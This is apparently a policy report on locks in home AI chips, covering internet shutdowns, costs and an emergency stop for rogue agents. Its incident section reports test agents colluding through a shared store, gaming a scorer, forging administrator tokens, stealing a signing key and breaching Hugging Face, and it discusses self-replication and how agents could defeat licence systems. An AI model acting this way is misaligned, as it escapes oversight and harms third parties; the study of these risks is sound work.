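Governments usually say they cut the internet to keep order, protect security or prevent cheating in exams. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) claims there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve such goals. The Internet Society campaigns against shutdowns, and a lack of evidence that they work does not show that they fail. Researchers have trouble measuring the effect on unrest because governments tend to cut the network when they expect trouble, so a rise in violence during a shutdown might have happened anyway. Iran's January protests ended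 during a blackout, but the security forces also killed thousands of people, so it is hard to tell whether the blackout helped end the protests.

The security benefit is equally unclear. Iran's communications minister said that about 500 communications sites came under attack during the war. Filterwatch reasonably asks how the blackout can have protected the country if the attacks continued, but nobody knows how many there would have been with the network on. The case for exam shutdowns seems weaker, because students can also cheat with ordinary phone calls and a hidden earpiece.

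Shutdowns rarely cut everyone off. Iranians got around blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through another computer, but these became very expensive. Tehran residents sometimes paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly 100 times the normal price, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). During Tanzania's election blackout of October 2025, people recorded police violence and sent the footage abroad in small batches. As more people turned to satellite internet, authorities and armed groups began to target it too. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 satellite cut-offs in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024.

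Estimates of the cost vary widely. Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct loss at $30 million to $40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice as much. Over 88 days, direct losses at that rate would total $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) cites an estimate of about $40 million a day from the fact-checking group FactNameh. *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* (Dovhaniuk, 2026) gives more than $6 million a day, which would total about $530 million over the same period.

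These figures probably cover different kinds of loss, and the published summaries don't explain the calculations. Air strikes and a blockade of Iranian ports were damaging the economy at the same time, so the blackout's effect is hard to isolate. Even the lowest figure is a large cost for a government to accept.

Courts have tried to restrain some governments, with mixed results. In January 2020, India's Supreme Court ruled that authorities could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish their orders, but it did not itself restore Kashmir's connection. Kenyan authorities blocked the messaging app Telegram in June 2025 despite a High Court injunction. That October, a new law gave a state committee more power to block websites and apps. Kobare reports that the High Court suspended key sections within a week and had declared the blocking powers unconstitutional by July 2026.

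### Cutting off one person

Iranian authorities have also cut off individuals by deactivating their SIM cards. Filterwatch (2024) interviewed more than fifty people affected, including journalists, activists, students and owners of online businesses. They had received no court order or official notice. If someone had several SIM cards, the authorities deactivated the one that person used for banking and other daily services. Seventeen interviewees had tried and failed to get a new card from another operator.

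The authorities then set conditions for restoring service. Officials showed people printed copies of their social media posts and told them to sign a promise not to publish anything similar. According to Radio Farda's *Speak Out, Lose Service*, a law professor who had commented on tensions with Israel had to delete critical posts and publish up to 20 supporting the state. Some people complied but did not get their service back. Iran International's *Disable the SIM, disable the citizen* (2025) suggests that the method appeals to the state because it avoids the spectacle and political consequences of an arrest.

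Filterwatch sought out people who had lost service, so its interviews show how the practice works but not how common it is. The practice is still the closest precedent for a key holder who renews a chip licence only if the owner accepts certain conditions. The Iranian authorities could easily check that someone had deleted a public post, but a key holder would find it much harder to check a promise about what a home agent would do in private.

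The practice also depends on knowing who holds each phone number. Since May 2024, Iran's judicial authorities have had access to citizens' civil registry, banking and mobile phone data, but no comparable register of graphics card owners exists.

### How a chip licence would differ from a shutdown

Governments can order shutdowns quickly because a few licensed operators, with offices and equipment in the country, run the networks. A foreign chipmaker would be harder to command, though Starlink, also a foreign company, disabled equipment in its customers' homes when Uganda ordered it to stop service. A chipmaker that wanted to keep selling in a country could face similar pressure. However, a graphics card without a lock needs nothing from its maker, unlike a Starlink terminal, which depends on the company's satellites.

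The two kinds of switch would also differ in how easily outsiders could notice their use. When a region goes offline, IODA and similar projects can measure the loss from abroad within minutes. Even so, Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of protest-related shutdowns in 2025. If a key holder refused a licence to one person, nobody outside the house would see any change, and the owner might not know whether the cause was a deliberate refusal, a faulty chip or a broken server. A count of refused licences would therefore probably miss even more cases than counts of shutdowns do.

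Refusing one licence would do the key holder almost no harm, whereas Iran's blackout hurt businesses across the country, including ones the government needed. In a national survey published by an Iranian official, only 8.2 percent of people wanted to keep the restrictions as they were. Iran reduced the political damage by exempting selected groups. Licences would make such exemptions much easier, because the key holder could keep signing for everyone except the people it wanted to stop. Economic and political damage is one of the main restraints on shutdowns, so a government might use a less damaging switch more often.

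On the other hand, a government would usually have less reason to stop an agent than to cut a network. Shutdowns prevent people from organising and from showing the world what the police are doing. An agent on a home computer can help write a leaflet, but people can write one without it, and they still need a network to send it. A government that mainly wanted to control communication might therefore see no need for chip licences.

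The record is good evidence that some states will disconnect millions of people from the internet, and that at least one will disconnect individuals and then bargain with them. It cannot show how those states would treat locked AI chips, because no government has yet had a licence system for people's home machines.

### When the network fails before the licence is renewed

A government that controlled the network would have a crude way to stop self-hosted agents on locked chips, even if it had no key and no key holder refused anyone a licence. An agent on an unlocked chip can keep working on local files during a shutdown. But if a chip needs a new licence from a server it cannot reach, its agent will stop when the chip's allowance runs out or at the next restart.

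How soon that happened would depend on the length of the licence. The table shows how many days the owner would spend without an agent if the licence expired after a fixed number of days, the owner had renewed it just before the network failed, and the machine stayed on throughout.

| Shutdown | Length in days | Days without an agent: one-day licence | Days without an agent: thirty-day licence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
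| Tanzania, October 2025 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Iran, January 2026 | about 20 | 19 | 0 |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | 88 | 87 | 58 |
| Tigray region, Ethiopia | about 819 | 818 | 789 |

Most shutdowns are much shorter than these. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre found that 70.8 percent lasted a day or less and 95.4 percent ended within thirty days. A fresh one-day licence would therefore have run out in about 29 percent of the shutdowns, and a fresh thirty-day licence in about 5 percent. These figures are rough because the data includes blocks on single services such as Facebook, which would not prevent a renewal. The longest shutdowns may become more common, as Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warn in *Deliberately forgotten* that shutdowns with no end date are increasing each year.

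Owners who waited until the last day to renew would have much less protection. If the network failed at a random moment, half of those with thirty-day licences would have less than fifteen days left. They could avoid this by renewing every few days, if the key holder allowed it.

If the meter counted operations instead of days, as in Petrie's off-switch design, a light user's licence would last longer than the table suggests. At two hours a day, an allowance for thirty days of continuous work would last 360 days. That would cover all of Iran's second blackout, but only if the machine never restarted. In a war, electricity often fails along with the network, so a backup battery might help the household more than a longer licence, unless the chip accepted licences stored in advance, as the firmware design allows.

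Petrie's remedies for a network failure are longer licences and other channels, such as satellite links. These would suit a data centre with a broken cable, but they would be less dependable against a government that cut the network on purpose and could target the satellite links too. A household could still give the request to a friend with an approved SIM card, or send it abroad with a traveller, as long as the computer stayed on until the answer came back.

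A very slow connection would also be enough to renew the licence. The machine with 1,000 security blocks exchanges about 80 kilobytes per renewal. Kashmir's slow mobile internet could have carried that in less than a minute, but only if the licence server had been on the list of approved sites.

The server's location would matter for the same reason. During Iran's second blackout, a licence server on the domestic network could have stayed reachable, so a government that held the key could have let people's agents keep running while it blocked foreign websites. If the only server had been in the United States, most locked machines in Iran would have stopped when their allowances ran out, whatever either government intended.

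A thirty-day licence would protect owners from most of these failures, but a key holder who learned of a fraud the day after issuing the licence might have to wait 29 days for the agent to stop.

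## Incidents, tests and scenario studies: a chip lock as an emergency stop

The need to stop a dangerous agent quickly is the best safety argument for putting a lock in a chip.

Suppose an agent escapes from whoever started it and copies itself onto other people's computers. Nobody has a list of those computers. Some are in countries that will not help, and some belong to people who have not noticed the agent. It may have changed the passwords or falsified the logs. An expiring licence could still stop it, because the key holder does not have to find the machine or get a signal to it.

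The lock would have to be in place before the emergency. In Petrie's example, a leading AI laboratory discovers that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can make biological weapons. Governments might then have days to act, but replacing the world's chips takes years.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents have already acted far outside their authority. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated computing environments (sandboxes) and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

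Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable.

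OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, describes how the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and found Hugging Face login details that users had accidentally exposed. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrative access to several clusters.

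OpenAI's report covers three episodes that a chip lock might have cut short:

| Episode | Where the models ran | Who could stop them | Time until someone did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over Artifactory, from 26 June | OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI | 9 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, from 11 July | OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI, by ending the test; Hugging Face, by closing its systems | 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
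| Agents take over part of OpenAI's own network, 19 July | OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI | About a day |

OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but its staff did not realise how serious the situation was. On 27 June a security alert led them to the agents' message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed it, and resumed cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

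A chip lock would probably not have stopped the agents any sooner. With one-day licences, a key holder would have renewed OpenAI's permission about a dozen times between 8 and 20 July, because nobody yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. An outside key holder who had seen the June alert might have been stricter than the on-call staff. But an inspector with the legal power to halt a test could have done the same without a lock.

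Hugging Face stopped the attack from its end by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack when it announced that it had contained it. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, so the attack was already winding down when Hugging Face cut off access.

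In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate on a serious attack that nobody asked for, but weaker evidence for a chip lock, because the agents' models never left machines that OpenAI controlled.

Agents have misbehaved in other cases too. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The count is a poor guide to how often agents on home machines go wrong, because it covers major developers' agents and includes faked results as well as escapes.

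The Hugging Face attack did not involve a self-hosted agent, the kind that a lock in a home computer would be meant to stop. The owner of such an agent can usually unplug the computer, so a lock would be most useful when the owner was away, had not noticed a problem, or wanted the agent to do harm.

### Tests of self-replication

The case for an emergency stop would be much stronger if agents could copy themselves onto unsupervised machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests for this ability with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of a company, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running.

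AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes self-replication test results for five leading models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described the increase in self-replication skills as fast, but AISI stresses that they were improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". Where possible, the tests use imitations of services such as payment processors and cloud providers. They also test each step separately, and AISI says a model that passed every step might still be unable to replicate from start to finish. The tests are therefore better evidence that a model cannot replicate than that it can.

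In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations it controlled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on.

METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust against attempts to shut them down. METR made that judgement before the Hugging Face attack, and newer models may be better at hiding.

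Whether a chip lock mattered would depend on where an agent copied itself. If it rented a server, the cloud company could close the account. If it broke into a home computer, the graphics card's memory would limit the size of the model it could run. A card with 24 gigabytes cannot hold a model that needs several hundred, so the first copies on home machines would probably be of smaller, weaker models.

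An agent can also use a computer without running its model there. In the Hugging Face attack, a small program on the company's servers fetched new commands every five seconds, while the model that wrote them ran at OpenAI. A chip lock on those servers would have made no difference, because the program didn't need an AI chip.

### RAND's study of last resorts

If an AI system spread around the world, governments would have few good ways to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened human survival or the continuity of government.

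The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage computers below. One explosion produces a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, but the damage to power grids could be catastrophic. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

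Shutting down the global internet would be less destructive but very hard. The most practical target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, which would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI running on the machines it had already reached.

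The remaining measure is to fight the AI with specialised software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other measures, but they are speculative and might themselves get out of control.

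Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus on preventing one. The study leaves "alternative hardware-based options" to future work, so it does not assess chip locks.

In theory, a lock compares well with all three measures. Like digital vermin, it would take away computing power, but without releasing software that copies itself, and the key holder could undo it by issuing new licences. It would also make an internet shutdown more effective, since machines with the lock could not renew their licences offline. But the comparison unfairly favours the lock, because Vermeer considers what the United States could do at short notice, while a lock would work only after years of preparation. The study also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which might be enough in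 a less extreme emergency.

RAND has also studied how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played senior US officials. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer networks around the world.

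The players said the United States had neither a plan nor the means to identify infected systems, track them and shut them down, and they wanted both. A chip lock would provide a way to shut machines down but would not help identify the infected ones. The players also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. The exercises show what experienced people would ask for in such a crisis, but they are not evidence that the crisis is likely, because RAND wrote the scenario.

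### A pause for large training runs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a June 2025 proposal revised that September, describes a "Compute Pause Button" meant to prevent such an emergency by stopping developers from training AI models above an agreed size. Its technical tools include expiring chip licences, limits on the number of calculations, restrictions on which models a chip can run, and chips that work only in fixed groups. A registry of chips, checks on buyers and limits on production would support these tools.

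The proposal gives two example limits, 10^25 calculations for a single training run and a cluster that can perform 10^20 calculations a second. A home GPU that performs 100 trillion calculations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the first limit. It would take a million such GPUs to reach the second, so even 100,000 hijacked home machines would reach only a tenth of it.

Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so the proposal recommends that experts revise the limits regularly. Even if they cut the training limit a thousandfold, one home GPU would still need more than three years to reach it. The proposal therefore supports putting locks in data centres but gives little reason to put them in home computers. A pause on training also would not stop agents that use existing models.

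### How long 100,000 machines would take to stop

A simple model can show what an emergency stop would achieve if agents did spread to home machines. In it, copies of a dangerous agent are running on 100,000 computers, 60 percent of which have chip locks. The key holder knows which computers they are and refuses all of them new licences from the same moment. The licences last a fixed time, each machine renews only when its licence runs out, and the expiry dates are evenly spread.

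A locked machine then has, on average, half a licence left. The other 40,000 machines carry on as before.

| Licence length | Average time until a locked machine halts | Longest time | Machines running after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 91,400 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 98,000 | 86,000 | 40,000 |

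Over the first 30 days, the agents would do 70 percent of the work they could have done without the stop if licences lasted thirty days, 47 percent if they lasted seven and 41 percent if they lasted one. Shortening licences from thirty days to seven would therefore help much more than shortening them from seven to one. Once licences lasted seven days, locking more machines would be more useful than shortening the licences further. With locks on 70 percent of the machines, the figure would fall from 47 to 38 percent. The real share of locked machines would depend on how quickly people replaced their computers.

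These results are optimistic, partly because an agent that expected a refusal could renew its licence every day. With thirty-day licences, nearly every locked machine would then have almost thirty days left when the refusals began. The key holder could forbid early renewal, but that would remove households' best protection against a network failure.

The key holder also needs time to discover the problem. In the July episode, OpenAI stopped its agents 12 days after they first reached the internet. If discovery also took 12 days here, the last locked machine would halt after 13 days with one-day licences, 19 with seven-day licences and 42 with thirty-day licences. Even one-day licences could expire too late to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents got deep into its systems in less than 13 hours.

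The agents on the 40,000 unlocked machines could spread again. If their number grew by 5 percent a day, they would be back to 100,000 in 19 days, all on machines that the key holder could not stop. A lock could therefore greatly reduce harm that depends on volume, such as email fraud, but it could not eradicate an agent that could replicate.

### Finding the right chips

The model also assumes that the key holder knows which chips to refuse, which would be the hardest part in practice. The victim of an attack sees the last computer the attack passed through. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through other people's accounts, a website that takes screenshots, and a program on a third company's cloud service. None of these would have led directly to the chips running the AI models.

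OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere and called Hugging Face to compare findings. It then took time to find all the copies of the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A key holder looking for copies in strangers' homes would have much less information than OpenAI had.

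Without a list of chips, the key holder would have to refuse a whole class. Suppose the 60,000 locked machines in the model all have the same popular graphics card, and ten million people own one. Stopping every card would also stop 9.94 million machines that had nothing to do with the attack, about 166 for each one that did. If each of those owners lost only $5 a day, together they would lose about $50 million a day, more than Afshin Kolahi's estimate of the daily direct loss from Iran's internet blackout.

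Some of these owners would be using their cards to respond to the attack, for example by searching their own software for flaws. Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than people's ability to fight back. The same test should apply to halting a whole class of chips.

A meter that counts work instead of days could reduce the harm to other owners. Suppose each allowance covers 24 hours of continuous work, and the key holder refuses everyone for two days. An agent that uses the GPU constantly will stop within a day. A household that leaves its computer on and uses the GPU for two hours a day will use only four hours of its allowance, so about one such household in six will run out. But a restart erases the allowance in Petrie's off-switch design, so anyone who turned their computer off at night couldn't use the GPU the next morning.

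### Other ways to stop an agent

People who need to stop an agent can already act on its network connection, its accounts, the machine itself or the systems it is attacking. These measures don't need a lock in the chip, so they also work against agents on unlocked machines.

| Measure | What someone has to know | What the agent might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network connection | Which connection it uses | Work offline or find another connection |
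| Close its accounts | Which accounts it uses | Open or steal others |
| Seize the machine | Where the machine is | Continue from a copy elsewhere |
| Repair the target | Which flaw it is using | Find another flaw |
| Refuse the chip licence | Which chip it runs on | Run until the licence expires, or move to an unlocked machine |

OpenAI and Hugging Face used several of these measures in July. Hugging Face replaced stolen login details before it knew who had taken them. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and at first blocked all outgoing network traffic from the research environment. Both companies could do this quickly because they controlled the systems involved.

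Repairing the target also protects it against human attackers, but a capable agent may find another way in. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about in Artifactory, but by 8 July its agents had reached the internet through Artifactory again.

Seizing machines is thorough but slow. At 100 computers a day, the police would need nearly three years to collect the 100,000 in the model.

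For one known home machine, cutting its internet connection would usually be better than refusing a licence. An internet provider can match an address to a subscriber and disconnect that household within minutes. The key holder would have to find out which chip the household owned and then wait for the licence to expire. After disconnection, the agent could keep working offline, but it could no longer send fraudulent emails or attack other computers.

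A chip lock becomes more useful when there are too many machines to deal with one by one, or when the danger comes from the computation itself. If an agent were designing a biological weapon on a computer with no internet connection, cutting the network would not stop it, and people might not even know it was there. Refusing licences to every chip of that class would stop the agent if its chip had a lock, but would also stop every other locked chip in that class.

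### If an agent captures the signing key

An agent might attack the licence system itself. OpenAI's agents have already attacked a similar system in Artifactory, which gives users signed tokens, small files that show what each user may do. On 26 June an agent forged an administrator's token with an invalid signature and submitted it with a genuine token. A flaw made Artifactory return a new administrator's token with a valid signature.

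On 13 July agents also stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign these tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found a copy of the key material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again.

A careful key holder would protect a licence key much better than this. In addition to shared signing, Petrie recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. These precautions would make the key much harder to steal, but they would protect less against the trick the agents used in June, when they got the server to sign for them without having the key. A service for millions of home machines would have to sign automatically, and its security modules would sign whatever requests the service approved. If several parties had to sign, an agent would have to deceive enough of their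 servers, which would be easier if they all ran the same software.

An agent that could obtain licences in this way would keep its locked machines running until someone repaired the service. A stolen key would be worse, because Petrie's security blocks would always accept licences signed with it. If the key holder then tried to halt the agent by withholding licences, only machines whose owners did not have the stolen key would stop.

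## Supply and replacement data: how many personal machines a lock would reach

If every home computer sold from tomorrow had a locked chip, nearly all personal agents would at first still run on unlocked machines. The lock would reach more owners each year as they replaced their computers. A lasting override would depend on how long replacement took, whether every large chipmaker took part, and how well old machines could still run an agent.

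### From a decision to a locked machine at home

Ansari estimates that a control would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to spread, using figures from Aarne and colleagues. The development figure appears in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a plan for data-centre chips. The plan includes limited controls on consumer GPUs only if the United States restricts their export. Its preferred option is for chipmakers to avoid the need for this by making consumer and data-centre chips less alike.

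CNAS notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the security features a lock needs, and that iPhones use these features to block unauthorised apps. It adds that a government could require a control years before using it. An inactive lock could therefore spread to home machines through ordinary upgrades before anyone's agent needed a licence.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting blog post, gives a longer estimate for chips that can resist a hostile state. It estimates three to seven years to develop them and three to five to replace the chips in major data centres, for a total of six to twelve years from early 2026. The post describes this timeline as feasible, not likely. It also reports that work on flex HEGs had stalled, with no active projects.

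Ansari argues that governments may have limited time to require locks. They can do so most easily while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, an advantage Ansari expects to fade between about 2032 and 2036. If chip firms began work at the start of 2027, the estimate from Aarne and colleagues would put widespread use of locks between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari's window is a judgement about uncertain trends. Ansari cites one assessment that China is years or even decades from making its own advanced chips, and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

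The window might close sooner for home machines because a personal agent doesn't need the most advanced chip. A factory several years behind TSMC could probably still make a chip that runs a useful model.

### Who makes the chips, and how long people keep them

An AI model on a home computer usually runs on a graphics processor from NVIDIA, AMD or Intel, or on a chip from Apple or Qualcomm that combines graphics with the main processor. All five companies are American, so a US law could in principle reach most personal machines sold outside China. A lock that only NVIDIA adopted would not reach any MacBook. The US government would find it much harder to command Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

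How long people keep their machines matters as much as who makes them. The calculations below assume six years, a round number rather than a measured one. It could be too low if old chips stay useful. CNAS (2026) found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in May 2026 than it had several years before, because demand had grown faster than supply. That evidence comes from data centres, but owners of gaming cards might also keep them longer if new ones were scarce or locked.

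Evidence about what agents do on these machines is limited. Published guides suggest light work such as news briefs and price checks. Tunguz, an investor, tried several models on a small sorting task. One local model generated 993 tokens to produce a six-word answer, which classified a message as scheduling and recommended a reply. The cloud model was faster. His test shows that at least one person finds local models usable for this kind of work, but not how many others do.

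### How far home models trail the frontier

Models that fit on a home machine are now months behind the best ones on public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compared two models of about 30 billion parameters with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched its low one. Both can run on a MacBook with their weights stored at lower precision. Both were far worse than GPT-5 at recalling facts, but Qwen did better on tests of agent tasks, scoring 55 to GPT-5's 46.

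In August Alibaba released a successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' main index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, put it one point behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, while Tunguz put it one point ahead. GLM-5.2 had come out two months earlier, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that it matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. By this measure, a model that runs on a laptop was about five and a half months behind the frontier.

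Other measurements suggest a longer lag:

- *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models of all sizes trailed by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot easily prepare for.
- In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber skills.
- In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models on one top gaming card. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

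A well-equipped home machine therefore plausibly lags by somewhat under a year, though the lag could be longer on unfamiliar tasks. Comparing scores from different versions of an index doesn't help estimate the lag. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 20 points on a later version of the same index, compared with 52 on the earlier one.

Many errands don't need a frontier model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested more than 20 local models on a million real chat and reasoning questions and found they could successfully answer 88.7 percent. These were single questions, whereas an agent has to get several steps right in a row. If each of the four rounds in the accountant errand had an 88.7 percent chance of success, and one failure spoiled the errand, the agent would succeed 62 percent of the time.

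### A model of the replacement of home machines

A simple model shows how fast a lock could spread. Suppose people buy the same number of machines every year and keep each for six years. Each year's machines are 30 percent faster than the previous year's, and every machine sold from year zero has a lock.

After two years, two of the six yearly batches in use have locks, or a third of the machines. If each batch is 30 percent faster than the one before, their speeds relative to the oldest are 1, 1.3, 1.69, 2.20, 2.86 and 3.71. These add up to 12.76, and the two locked batches contribute 6.57, or 51 percent.

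The table gives the locked share of machines first and the locked share of computing power second.

| Case | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every maker adds the lock; machines last six years | 33% / 51% | 67% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Makers with 30 percent of sales stay outside | 23% / 36% | 47% / 57% | 70% / 70% |
| Every maker adds the lock; machines last nine years | 22% / 45% | 44% / 72% | 67% / 88% |

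In the first case, the key holder could halt most home computing power within two years of the first sale of a locked machine, even though two-thirds of machines would still have no lock. The share of computing power matters more when an emergency stop is meant to prevent high-volume harm, and the share of machines matters more when it is meant to prevent a single damaging act.

Year zero, when the first locked machines go on sale, comes only after chipmakers develop the lock. If they began development at the start of 2027, sales would begin in mid-2028 on the fast schedule and at the start of 2031 on the slow one. The last unlocked machines would wear out between mid-2034 and the start of 2037. At the start of 2032, when Ansari's window might begin to close, 58 percent of home machines would have locks on the fast schedule and 17 percent on the slow one. No law yet requires chipmakers to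 begin, since the current American bill exempts home machines.

Advance warning would slow the lock's spread. If people bought twice as many machines as usual in the year before it arrived, and later sales stayed normal, the locked share after four years would be 57 percent instead of 67 percent. A dormant lock would give buyers less reason to stock up, at least until they expected somebody to use it.

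A government that did not want to wait could try to lock machines already in people's homes. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists firmware updates, retrofitting parts and scrapping old chips as options. These are expensive but possible in data centres. At home, an update needs the owner's cooperation, a retrofit needs a technician to visit each computer, and scrapping would mean confiscating property that millions of people bought legally.

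### A large maker outside the scheme

The share of machines without the lock eventually falls to zero if every maker takes part, but it never falls below 30 percent if makers with 30 percent of sales don't.

Slower chips from outside suppliers would not reduce the number of unlocked machines, only their computing power. If these chips ran at half the speed of locked ones, locked machines would supply 82 percent of all computing power after six years, but three machines in ten would still be unlocked. Many of those would run an agent well enough for everyday errands.

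The outsiders' share would probably grow too, because buyers who dislike the lock would have a reason to buy elsewhere. If that share rose from 30 to 50 percent of sales and stayed there, the key holder would eventually reach only half of the machines.

A state could ban imports of unlocked machines, but the ban would have no effect in the country where they are made. The lock might then cover most machines in the United States and Europe but few in China.

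The models are also outside a Western key holder's control. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from laboratories in China. An owner with an old American graphics card could therefore keep getting better models even if American companies stopped releasing theirs.

### Better models on old chips

Small models keep improving, which makes old machines more useful as substitutes. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a ranking from November 2026, the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon scores 263, ahead of the 254 scored by Gemma 4 31B, the model that matched GPT-5's low setting in April. At half a byte per parameter, Gemma's weights take up 15.5 gigabytes and K2 Horizon's 3.5. K2 Horizon would therefore fit on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, which could not hold Gemma.

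Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that within roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Qwen 3.8 27B was already about level with GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index in August, although one index measures only some of a model's abilities.

The replacement model can include this kind of progress. Suppose an agent at year zero needs a machine as fast as the last unlocked batch. If its needs never change, only that batch, 17 percent of all machines, can serve as unlocked substitutes two years later. But if better algorithms halve the computation the agent needs each year, every machine still in use is fast enough after two years, and unlocked substitutes make up 67 percent of all machines. After four years, the share is 33 percent with the better algorithms and 17 percent without them.

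People would also have less reason to throw old machines away. If machines last nine years instead of six, a third would still be unlocked six years after the lock is introduced, though those unlocked machines would supply only 12 percent of the computing power.

A regulator might respond by extending the lock to weaker chips. Ansari cites a warning that adjusting limits to catch very small AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. In homes, the lock would have to cover cheap laptops and phones, and eventually the ordinary processors used for everything else.

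### Independence on an ageing machine

These figures can be read to mean that a lock would become less effective over time. Some people would keep their old machines, others would buy from makers outside the scheme, and better algorithms would make both kinds of machine more capable. Chinese laptops might be able to replace the last unlocked American computers by the time those wear out.

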